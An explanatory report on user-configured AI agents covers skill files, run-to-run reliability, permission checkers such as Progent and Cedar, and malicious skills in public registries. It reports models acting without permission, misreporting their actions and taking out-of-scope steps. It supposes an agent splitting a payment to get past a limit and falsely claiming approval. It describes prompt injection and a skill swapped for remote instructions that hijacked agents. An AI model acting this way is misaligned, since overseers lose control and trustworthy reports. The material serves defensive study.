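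Fourteen pairs reached what the researchers considered a good level within half an hour, although the weakest of these still missed nearly half of their targets. The circles attracted the cart, but many players concluded that they repelled it. When the cart began to move towards a circle, the pole tipped the other way, and the agent drove the cart back under the pole, away from the circle. One player who described the effect as "the opposite of gravity" belonged to the pair that hit the most targets, 103 out of 120.

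Boulard and colleagues call this an operating representation, and argue that the true explanation might have confused players. Their argument is persuasive for steering in real time, because a player sees each effect at once and can compensate. But when the clerk's agent works through the mail while she is out, she has to know in advance what it will do with an invoice she has not seen.

The study gives only weak evidence about new situations. Later levels added slopes, wind and bumps, and pairs lost their first game after moving up a level in 11 of 15 cases. But they also lost 27 of the 48 games that followed a win without a change of level, and the new levels were harder, so the losses cannot be attributed to a wrong theory. Nobody asked the players to predict what the cart would do, and neither Kim and colleagues nor Ziegler and colleagues included such a test.

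*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did include one. Its 43 participants, recruited through a university mailing list, worked with a neural network that classified incomes, house prices and heart disease. The system displayed its reasoning as a decision tree, a branching set of rules like "if the house is older than 40 years, go left". One group could only read the tree. A second could rewrite it, which changed the network to match, and a third could also have the system suggest improvements to their rules. For each of 20 cases per topic, participants predicted the network's answer, first with the tree hidden and then with it visible.

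| Correct predictions, tree hidden → tree in view | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 66.6% → 77.1% | 80.6% → 87.5% | 81.4% → 91.9% |
| House price | 61.6% → 61.9% | 82.5% → 89.6% | 80.6% → 87.6% |
| Heart disease | 60.5% → 74.4% | 89.2% → 92.8% | 84.4% → 93.9% |

People who edited the rules predicted the system much better than people who only read them. One participant explained, "I know the rule well because I created it." Seeing the tree barely helped readers with house prices. Any product that shows a user a finished draft and asks her to approve it may have the same problem.

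However, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of editing because the groups were predicting different systems. Editors predicted a network that followed their own rules, while readers predicted one that the researchers had deliberately trained on data that conflicted with the background rule given to all participants. Editing also lowered the network's accuracy on the data it had originally learned from, from 78.9 percent for readers to 59.8 percent after editing by hand and 69.9 percent with suggestions. On data that matched the background rule, editing raised accuracy from 49.5 percent to 71.4 percent by hand and 75.7 percent with suggestions. Editing made the network agree with what people believed, so its effect on accuracy depended on whether those beliefs were right for the data.

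### When the text is clear and the agent departs from it

Skill files seem to address Lau's complaint about black boxes. The clerk can open SKILL.md, find the line about 1,000 euros and change it in seconds. How much she can learn about the system's behaviour from reading the file depends on how the text affects that behaviour.

CoScripter ran the same lines the user read, and the only uncertainty was in matching them to a web page. Liu and colleagues derived their text from the code that had produced the answer. The trees in Chen and colleagues' study approximated the network and agreed with it in about 97 percent of cases, so even a careful reader would have mispredicted the network about 3 percent of the time. A skill file is less closely tied to the system's behavior than any of these, since an agent can fail to open it or misapply it without any change to the text.

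Having the agent explain its actions as it works does not close this gap. In the soccer system, the model that wrote the program also wrote the avatar's spoken reasons. The avatar could announce "Lane to teammate is clear" whenever the program's condition was met, even if the condition measured the wrong thing. Likewise, an agent could report that it had checked the invoice against the limit even if it had wrongly used the pre-tax amount.

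All of this assumes that the user reads the text. No published study seems to have measured how many people read a drafted skill before saving it, though both OpenAI and Anthropic rely on that step. The nearest evidence comes from Ziegler and colleagues, whose participants largely ignored the written summaries and debugging steps that Copilot supplied with its code, even though they had a broken map and a reason to look for help. A clerk whose recording has produced a tidy five-step draft has less reason to look closely, but her draft is also much shorter than Copilot's answers, which may make her more likely to read it.

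Chen and colleagues' results suggest asking her for more than approval. Before saving, she could write down what the agent should do with invoices of 340, 1,000 and 1,400 euros, then run all three and compare the outcomes with what she wrote. This makes her produce the rule herself and tests the agent as well as the text. She should check the outcomes in the spreadsheet and her sent mail, not in the agent's summary.

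## Whether configured behaviour repeats

Suppose the agent correctly handles the clerk's test invoices for 340, 1,000 and 1,400 euros. Two weeks later, it enters another invoice for 1,400 euros without writing to the manager, although nobody has changed the skill file. The difference may be due to chance. The provider may also have replaced the model, a screen or tool may look different, or the agent's context may have contained different text.

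### Why the same file can give a different result

The model picks each token partly by chance. If "write to the manager" has a probability of 95 percent and "add the row" has 5 percent, the agent skips the approval in about one run in twenty. One unlikely choice can also change the rest of the run.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, but results can still differ between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that providers process many users' requests in batches, which can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such a small difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens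 the model picks. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times on each of a set of desktop tasks. It completed about 78 percent of the tasks at least once, but only about 36 percent all ten times. Removing randomness can make a model repeat its mistakes as consistently as its successes. When they ran three smaller models at temperature zero, without the batch effect, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose by about five percentage points for two of the models but fell from 22.2 to 16.6 percent for the third.

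**A new model version** assigns different probabilities to the same text. Users may not know that they have one, since providers can replace the model behind an unchanged name, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, 20 times on each of 18 models. The instructions and tools stayed the same. These are the results for three OpenAI models:

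| Model | Average success | Tasks completed in all 20 runs | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |

On the insurance tasks, a business that moved from GPT-5.4 to Astra would have seen average success fall from 62.7 to 46.6 percent. Many more tasks would have worked every time, but the number that never worked would have tripled.

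A model update can also improve both average success and success on every run. In *BC-Bench* (2026), a test on business software, replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 raised the average success rate at fixing bugs by 5.3 percentage points and the share of bugs fixed in all five runs by 11.9 points.

**A changed screen or tool** alters what the agent reads, even if a person would hardly notice the change. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop in two of three runs. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent. GPT-5 also did slightly worse, though not significantly, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed.

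Tools that return text may cause less trouble. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) changed details such as field names and date formats, and most models did about as well as before. Neither test covers a redesign that moves a button to another page or adds a step.

**Different surrounding text**, such as earlier messages, opened emails or the descriptions of other skills, changes how likely the model is to produce a given output. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's experiment, installing 1,000 unrelated skills more than halved the share of needed skills that agents opened.

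The wording of a request also affects how often agents succeed. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each instruction. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes their results, the 15 models kept between 76 and 96 percent of their original success rate. A reworded request such as "Put the Acme bill in the sheet" may therefore work less often than the one the clerk tested.

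### The chance that every run succeeds

An average success rate does not show how often a task works several times in a row. As with the steps of a chain, independent chances multiply, so if a task succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance that k runs all succeed is pᵏ. For a set of N tasks, repeated-run success is the average of these chances:

R(k) = (p₁ᵏ + p₂ᵏ + … + p_Nᵏ) / N

If every task succeeds 90 percent of the time, the figure for eight runs, R(8), is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. If half the tasks always succeed and the other half succeed 80 percent of the time, the average success rate is still 90 percent, but R(8) is (1 + 0.8⁸) / 2, or about 58 percent.

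Suppose skills divide in this second way. Before the clerk tries hers, there is a 50 percent chance that it always works. One successful run raises this to 1 / (1 + 0.8), or 56 percent, and eight successful runs raise it to 86 percent. A single success is therefore almost no reason to trust the skill. According to *AgentWorld* (2026), a common mistake in testing agents is to run a task once, see it succeed and declare it ready.

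Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced this measure for agents under the name pass^k. Since nobody knows a task's true p, they estimate pass^k from n runs, of which c succeeded:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If a task succeeds in eight of ten runs, only one of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contains no failure, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2 percent. Calculating 0.8⁸ gives 16.8 percent, but that method overestimates pass^8 on average. Both estimates are rough with only ten runs.

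In τ-bench, an agent for a shop or an airline has to follow a written policy while talking to a customer played by another language model. A program checks whether the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, succeeded in about 61 percent of single runs on the shop tasks. When each task was run eight times, it succeeded every time on only about 25 percent of them. If it had had the same 61 percent chance on every task, that figure would have been about 2 percent, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

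Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks because later checks had found errors in the other 24. Two successors, τ²-bench and τ³-bench, followed in 2025 and 2026.

### Better averages, uneven reliability

Recent models still show a large gap between succeeding once and succeeding repeatedly. The test closest to the clerk's work is *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026), in which agents fill in audit spreadsheets from a company's files. A task might require tracing a recorded sale to an order, an invoice and a shipping confirmation. The researchers ran 45 such tasks eight times on each of 11 models.

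Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 69 percent of single runs and all eight runs on 44 percent of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 66 percent of single runs, but all eight on only 31 percent of the tasks. Someone choosing between them by single-run average would have missed most of the difference in consistency.

The standard was strict, since a spreadsheet had to pass all of about ten checks, and Opus 5.5 passed 96 percent of the individual checks. But an auditor would still have to find the remaining errors. For example, agents filled in work from whatever information they had instead of recording that the necessary documents were missing.

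*Bank-World* (2026) reports similar results. A Gemini model completed 19 of 25 banking tasks at least once in eight attempts, but completed none of them all eight times. An Opus model completed 17 tasks at least once, and completed six of those all eight times.

Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has not risen as fast as average success across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy climbed steadily, while the researchers' overall reliability score improved only a little. The score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, a set of open-ended assistant tasks. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

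This score measures something different from pass^k. It combines consistency with robustness to changes and with how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. For a task with an observed success rate of p̂, the consistency of the outcome is

(2p̂ − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36 for consistency, while one that fails every time scores the maximum of 1. If an agent goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time, its score for that task falls from 1 to 0, even though its user is better off.

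Repeated-run success may have improved even though the score is flat. When success rates are already high, a small gain in the average can greatly increase the chance that all eight runs succeed. Raising p from 90 to 95 percent, for instance, raises p⁸ from 43 to 66 percent. The improvement in *BC-Bench* was likewise larger for repeated success than for the average. But both fell from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a newer model does not guarantee more dependable results. The Princeton study also covers only two benchmarks, with one agent set-up for each, and other kinds of work may show a different trend.

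### What thirty successful runs show

Suppose the clerk tests her skill 30 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of this happening is (1 − q)³⁰. Setting it to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that her result still allows at 95 percent confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Thirty successes in a row are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10 percent. The same calculation for other numbers of runs gives:

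| Successful runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The rule assumes independent runs and future cases that resemble the tests. Since large invoices are rare, 30 randomly chosen invoices would barely test approvals. To get the same assurance about approvals, she needs 30 successful runs with large invoices. The invoices should also come from different suppliers, since 30 runs on one invoice show only how dependably the agent handles that invoice.

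### Saved code, fixed versions and stored tests

The easiest way to make behaviour more repeatable is to write clearer instructions. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 completed in all three runs rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent, and the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 61.2 to 67.3 percent. They took the missing details from the programs that checked the results, so their instructions were probably clearer than most users would write.

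A user can remove more of the variation by having the agent save a successful run as ordinary code. The script might read the number after "Total including tax", compare it with 1,000 and either add the row or write to the manager. It does the same thing every time it gets the same invoice, as long as the software around it hasn't changed.

However, the script cannot adapt. If a supplier starts writing "Balance due", the script may stop or pick up the wrong number, and the clerk needs someone to repair it. She can keep some flexibility by having a model read the invoices, as in her invoice chain, but the model's reading can still vary between runs.

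Saving the plan in words does not have the same effect. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had the three smaller models reuse one written plan for each task, again at temperature zero. The share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 12.5 percent in ordinary runs to 18.8 percent for one model, and from 15.2 to 16.9 percent for another. For the third it stayed practically the same. A written plan still leaves the model to choose every click, which a script would fix. The experiment did not test scripts, so it does not show how much more dependable they would be.

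Fixing the model version prevents the second kind of change, but not the other three. Developers can often request a specific version by name, while people who use a chat app usually have to choose from the models on its menu. OpenAI's programming interface also returns a "system fingerprint", a code that helps developers notice changes to the system that runs the model. A user who stays with an old version misses improvements like the one in *BC-Bench*, and only postpones the change, because providers eventually retire old models.

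Stored test cases, which programmers call regression tests, can reveal changes in behaviour but not prevent them. The clerk could keep her three test invoices, a credit note and a blurred scan, with the correct result for each, and rerun them whenever the model, the skill file or the accounting software changed. The tests need a copy of the spreadsheet and a dummy address for the manager so that they don't create real entries or send real messages.

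Each test case needs several runs. If an update lowers the success rate on large invoices from 100 to 80 percent, a single run will miss the problem 80 percent of the time, while eight runs will miss it 17 percent of the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which makes it harder to excuse a disappointing result.

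Running five cases eight times each makes 40 runs. Opus 5.5 averaged $3.30 and 11 minutes per run in the audit test, and at that rate the 40 runs would cost $132 and take more than seven hours one after another. Invoice runs should be much quicker and cheaper, but the clerk also has to keep the tests up to date. If her office raises the approval limit to 1,500 euros, the stored result for the 1,400-euro invoice becomes wrong, and she has to correct both it and the skill file.

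## Limits that software enforces outside the model

Stored tests can show the clerk that her agent has begun to skip approvals, but they can't stop a payment. A permission rule is a condition that ordinary software checks before each action. Depending on the result, the software allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. An instruction only influences what the model proposes. With a permission rule, the model can still propose a payment of 1,400 euros, but no money moves until the software has checked the payment.

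More capable models still need such checks. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Neither article gives a failure rate. The model had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it difficult to balance this persistence against staying within limits. OpenAI said it would look for the cause.

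The UK's AI Security Institute saw something similar in GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model that OpenAI did release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the institute ran simulated security exercises and, in some of them, told the model that anything not listed was out of scope. The model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, for instance because it considered the action harmless. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have realised that the exercise was a simulation. Even so, a clearer instruction would not have helped in those runs, because the model had already understood the original.

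### Checking three calls

Suppose the clerk's office now lets the agent pay invoices as well as enter them. The agent cannot move money directly. It writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments, and other software carries the call out. The checker sits between the two. The office's rule is that no payment above 1,000 euros goes out without the manager's approval, which takes two lines:

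```
forbid pay_invoice when 1000 < amount, fallback ask the manager
allow  pay_invoice when amount <= 1000
```

This is a simplified version of the notation that Shi, He and colleagues (2025) designed for agents in *Progent*. For each call, their checker goes through that tool's rules, with the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules. The first rule whose condition is true decides the outcome. If no rule's condition is true, the checker blocks the call.

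| Call the agent proposes | What the checker finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `pay_invoice("Acme", 340)` | 1000 < 340 is false, 340 <= 1000 is true | Allowed |
| `pay_invoice("Nordia", 1400)` | 1000 < 1400 is true | Referred to the manager |
| `change_bank_details("Acme", ...)` | No rule mentions this tool | Blocked |

The same call under the same rules always gets the same result, whatever the model has read or overlooked. Progent's built-in referral goes to the user, so the office would have to make sure the request reaches the manager instead of the clerk.

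The comparison is reliable because the checker reads the same amount that the bank receives. If the agent misreads 1,400 as 140, it pays too little but stays within the limit. A rule about adding rows to the spreadsheet would be weaker because it could allow a misread amount through, as in the clerk's invoice chain.

The checker also needs a call that contains an amount. An agent that pays by clicking a button on the bank's website may send only the position of the click. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot yet handle agents that work through a graphical interface. A payment skill recorded on screen would therefore need a payment tool whose calls include the amount before this rule could cover it.

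### Progent, AgentSpec and Cedar

Progent's main purpose is to protect agents against prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Since each task needs different permissions, a language model drafts a set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of all calls that the rules P allow, new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

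A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

New rules take effect without approval if they allow nothing the old rules did not. Changing "pay up to 1,000 euros" to "pay Acme up to 1,000 euros" passes, while changing it to "pay up to 5,000 euros" needs approval. In the tests, only 6 percent of changes needed approval. An organisation can also set fixed rules that override these, so an employer's limit of 500 euros would hold even if the clerk's skill file allowed 1,000.

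On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection in tasks such as banking and e-mail, Progent with GPT-4o cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. The test approved every proposed expansion automatically, as a careless user might. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people easily make mistakes writing them.

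Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, use a format close to a trigger-action rule:

```
rule @large_payment
trigger PayInvoice
check amount_above_1000
enforce user_inspection
end
```

This is easy to read, but `amount_above_1000` is a small Python function that someone has to write, and it could contain the wrong number. In return, AgentSpec can express more. A rule can respond to an event, such as a red light ahead of a self-driving car, and its function can use the agent's full history so far. The rule can stop the agent, substitute another action or have the model reconsider, though the last option guarantees nothing because the model still makes the decision.

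In a test with a household robot agent, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop, across ten categories. However, the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 58.62 to 54.26 percent. In a second test, with an agent that writes code, the rules flagged 333 programs. The researchers inspected these and judged 58 harmless. They had written the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the rules would probably do worse against unforeseen dangers.

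Cedar is a general language for access rules from AWS, Amazon's cloud division. In March 2026, AWS made it available to all customers of AgentCore, its platform for running agents, as AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced. The platform checks each call at a gateway between the agent and its tools. The clerk's rule for small payments would look roughly like this:

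```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"PayInvoice", resource)
when { context.input.amount <= 1000 };
```

Cedar has no loops and keeps no record of earlier calls, which makes its rules simple enough for software to analyse mathematically. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a refund rule for customers who are both "Gold" and "Platinum". Nobody can be both, so the rule could never permit anything, and the analysis reports this before the rule goes into use. It also shows whether an edited rule permits more than the old version did. But it won't catch someone typing 10,000 instead of 1,000, because the rule is still consistent.

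| | Progent | AgentSpec | Cedar in AgentCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| A call that no rule covers | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Referral to a person | Built in | Built in | Needs a separate approval step |
| Published tests | Prompt injection | Risky code, household robots, driving | None in AWS's account |
| Cost in ordinary tasks | Little or none reported | 4.4 percentage points fewer safe robot tasks | No figures in AWS's account |

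The tests measured different things, so these results aren't a ranking of the languages. For an office, the first row matters most because the agent may gain new tools. AgentSpec lets the agent use a new tool until someone writes a rule against it, whereas the other two block the tool until someone permits it.

### One invoice paid in two parts

Suppose the agent pays an invoice for 1,400 euros in two instalments of 700. The checker compares each payment with the 1,000-euro limit and allows both, so the agent pays the full amount without the manager's approval. The checker applied the rule correctly, but the rule limits single payments, and the office meant to limit the total paid for an invoice.

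To catch this, the software needs a record of earlier payments. AWS has added a second language, Dogwood, for this. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a Dogwood rule can count earlier actions, add up their amounts or require that a certain action came first. With a limit on the total paid to one supplier within 24 hours, the first payment of 700 euros would go through, but the second would fail because it would bring the total to 1,400. Dogwood covers only actions in the same session and looks back 24 hours at most, so the office would need its accounting system to enforce a monthly limit.

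Dogwood can also supply the approval step that Cedar lacks. AWS's example permits a sale of shares only if someone approved the same sale within the past hour. The office could likewise permit a payment of 1,400 euros only after the manager had approved that invoice and amount. With a one-hour limit, an approval she gave in the evening would expire before the agent tried to pay the next morning.

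InfoQ (2026) reports that these checks can take longer as the record of past events grows, and that Cedar's mathematical analysis does not work for conditions about the past. A running total can also block a legitimate payment. If Acme sends two separate invoices for 700 euros on the same day, a limit per supplier would stop the second payment. Adding up payments by invoice number would avoid this if the agent enters the right number.

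### From a sentence to a rule

The clerk is unlikely to write Cedar herself. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. It assessed whether each system required little effort from the user, gave the rules a formal basis, and enforced them without depending on a model's judgement. No system fully achieved all three. Several let the user describe a rule in ordinary language and have a model translate it, which saves effort but can introduce errors.

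How accurately plain language can be translated into rules depends on the model and the wording. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested models on turning help-desk requests into changes to access rules. Accuracy ranged from 24.2 percent for the weakest model to 96.9 percent for the best. Several models were nearly perfect on simple requests, but only the most capable handled abstract ones reliably. "Block payments above 1,000 euros" should therefore translate more reliably than "don't let it spend too much", which gives no figure.

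Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules, which stopped 87 percent of risky programs in the code test. The model made mistakes in its rules for the robot. It turned a guideline about dangerous pouring into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another rule failed to flag heating a kettle filled with wine as unsafe. A user would soon notice that the robot wasn't watering her plants, but she might not discover the gap in the kettle rule until the robot heated the wine.

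Software can catch some translation errors. AWS checks that a draft refers to tools that exist and runs the Cedar analysis on it. It also advises customers to review generated rules and test them in log-only mode, which records decisions without enforcing them. In the log, the clerk would see that a draft rule would have blocked an invoice for exactly 1,000 euros.

*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) adds a check that each finished rule keeps the meaning of the original text. Software writes the rule back as an English sentence, and a model compares that sentence with the original. If the two differ, a person reviews the rule. As with AutoTap's requirements, the user has a single sentence to check, but still has to judge whether it states the right limit.

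### Ask me later

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tests permissions that people set by choosing from a menu, so they do not have to write or translate anything. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or rejected every action, and a second left the decisions to a model. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

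The people who set their own rules had the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the group that decided on each action separately, and 14.5 points fewer than the model did. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked, and then they often said yes. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants approved 133, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. An "ask" rule blocks an unrequested action only if the user refuses it. Yan compared whole designs, and so could not isolate why this group approved so many.

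Developers also approve most permission requests, including 97 percent of those from Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers may have been less careful because they were working in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose.

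Anthropic used these results to justify having a model review actions instead, and in October 2026 it announced that this would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. The model blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but this check relies on a model's judgement. In Claude Code, users' explicit permission rules still apply before the model's review, except for "allow" rules so broad that they would permit almost any command.

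For the clerk's office, these findings favour a precise approval threshold over a general instruction to ask first. If one invoice in twenty is above 1,000 euros, the manager gets five requests per hundred invoices instead of a hundred. Each request should name the supplier and the amount, so she can decide without opening the agent's whole record. Even the testers who saw the dangerous command early mostly approved it, so fewer requests alone won't make her read them.

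### Purposes and unwritten limits

An agent pays Acme 900 euros for paper that never arrived. The checker allows the payment because the tool is permitted and the amount is below the limit. The call does not show whether the office owes the money. The office could add a rule that compares each payment with a delivery record, but the software would then check the record, not the reason for the payment. Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not protect against a related case, in which someone influences an agent to prefer one of several products it may legitimately buy.

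Progent also checks only an agent's tool calls, not its messages to the user. An agent could falsely tell the clerk that the manager had approved a payment. The clerk should look for approvals in the checker's log, which the model does not write.

Blocking everything that no rule permits keeps the agent from using tools nobody thought of, but it can still use a permitted tool in circumstances nobody foresaw. A rule that lets the agent pay up to 1,000 euros also lets it pay a supplier the office has never dealt with. If the payment tool accepts other currencies and the rule checks only the number, an invoice for 950 pounds passes even when it is worth more than 1,000 euros. And if nobody ever states the approval limit, neither a person nor a model can turn it into a rule. If someone has then allowed `pay_invoice` without a limit, the checker lets the next payment of 1,400 euros through.

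## Shared configurations, recorded secrets and responsibility

The clerk can download an invoice skill from a public registry, a website that lists skills for anyone to install, instead of writing her own. It may well be better than hers, but installing it puts a stranger's instructions, and perhaps scripts, on a computer that can open her mail and the office's accounts.

A shared skill is therefore more like an installed program than a document. The agent may follow its text and run its scripts with the clerk's own access. Because the agent sees only a script's output, it can't tell what else the script did. Security researchers demonstrated this in December 2025 with a skill for making GIF images (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*). Its script also downloaded ransomware, which encrypts a user's files, while the agent received ordinary results.

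Permission rules offer limited protection here. If a rule lets the agent run scripts, the checker may receive only the call that starts a script, not the actions the script then takes. Protection depends more on how the skill is set up to run. The same skill runs in an isolated environment through Anthropic's API, but has the user's full access in Claude Code unless she turns on its isolation options.

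### From a registry to the user's computer

In early 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub, the main marketplace for an agent called OpenClaw, required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old. ClawHub stores the skills itself, while other registries mostly link to GitHub, a site where developers keep their code. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found 121 listed skills whose links led to seven abandoned GitHub addresses. A stranger could have claimed these addresses and replaced the skills.

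Users choose a skill by its name, description and number of downloads. Attackers imitate the names of popular skills and inflate their own download counts. Installing a skill copies its files to the user's computer, and one approval covers every later use. According to Li and colleagues, this approval also covers changes the skill's author makes afterwards.

A skill's behavior can change even when its files stay the same. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a harmless skill that directed agents to a web page for further instructions. They advertised it on Instagram to designers, marketers and other non-developers. After the skill had passed review and every scanner they tried, they changed the web page and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The same group found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills, about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that could change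 in this way.

Removing a skill from a registry doesn't remove it from users' computers. A malicious skill on the registry skills.sh had more than 1.7 million recorded installations in July 2026. The sites that hosted it took it down within twelve hours of being told, but existing copies remained. The number of victims is less certain than the number of installations because the attackers also manipulated the skill's ranking.

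### Careless skills and malicious ones

A careless skill has a weakness its author did not intend, such as a script that downloads the latest version of another program without checking what has changed. A malicious skill is designed to do harm, such as stealing passwords. Both can hurt the user, but they require different remedies, and the best-known statistic about skills combines them.

That statistic comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces and analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, very short files and other unsuitable entries. Their software searched the instructions and scripts for risky patterns, and a language model then reviewed the matches. This process found at least one weakness in 26.1 percent of the analysed skills. The odds of a weakness were about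 twice as high for skills with scripts as for those with instructions only.

When the researchers compared the software with experts' judgements of 200 skills, 86.7 percent of its warnings were correct, and it found 82.5 percent of the skills with a weakness. The false alarms and misses roughly cancel out, so 26 percent is a reasonable estimate of how many skills have a weakness. But "weakness" here includes deliberate attacks, careless mistakes and merely risky features, such as broad access to files, and the researchers acknowledge that their method cannot reliably tell these apart. They considered the weaknesses in 5.2 percent of the skills serious enough to suggest malicious intent.

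A second study, of skills collected from the same marketplaces a month later, confirmed far fewer malicious ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and found them in 4,287. They ran each of the 4,287 on an isolated test system containing fake passwords, and two researchers examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 percent of the total, and a single attacker was responsible for more than half. This is a minimum, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and would have missed a skill that waited longer before acting.

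ClawHub had a much larger problem. Li and colleagues cite a count by the security firm Antiy, and *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites one by Cisco. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), of the security company Snyk, examined skills by hand in *Technical Report*, as did Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) in *MalSkillBench*.

| Who counted | Malicious skills on ClawHub | What the count covers |
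|---|---|---|
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 76 | Cases confirmed by hand, without time to review every warning |
| Antiy, February 2026 | At least 1,184 | One campaign, run from twelve accounts |
| Cisco, March 2026 | More than 800 | The same campaign |
| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | 703 | Cases confirmed by hand, including skills recovered after removal |

Cisco put its count at roughly 20 percent of the registry, which implies a total of about 4,000 skills, ClawHub's approximate size in early February. By 9 March the registry listed 18,412 skills, and 800 would have been only 4 percent of them. The counts also reflect a few mass uploads. Two accounts had published 81 percent of the skills that Guo and colleagues collected, so a user's risk depended heavily on whether she came across one of those accounts.

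### What the surrounding project explains

Estimates also differ because scanners flag different skills as suspicious. Holzbauer and colleagues gathered 238,180 skills and found that the share flagged ranged from 3.8 to 41.9 percent, depending on the scanner and the marketplace. Of the 27,111 skills on skills.sh that five scanners had all checked, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and only 33 by all five.

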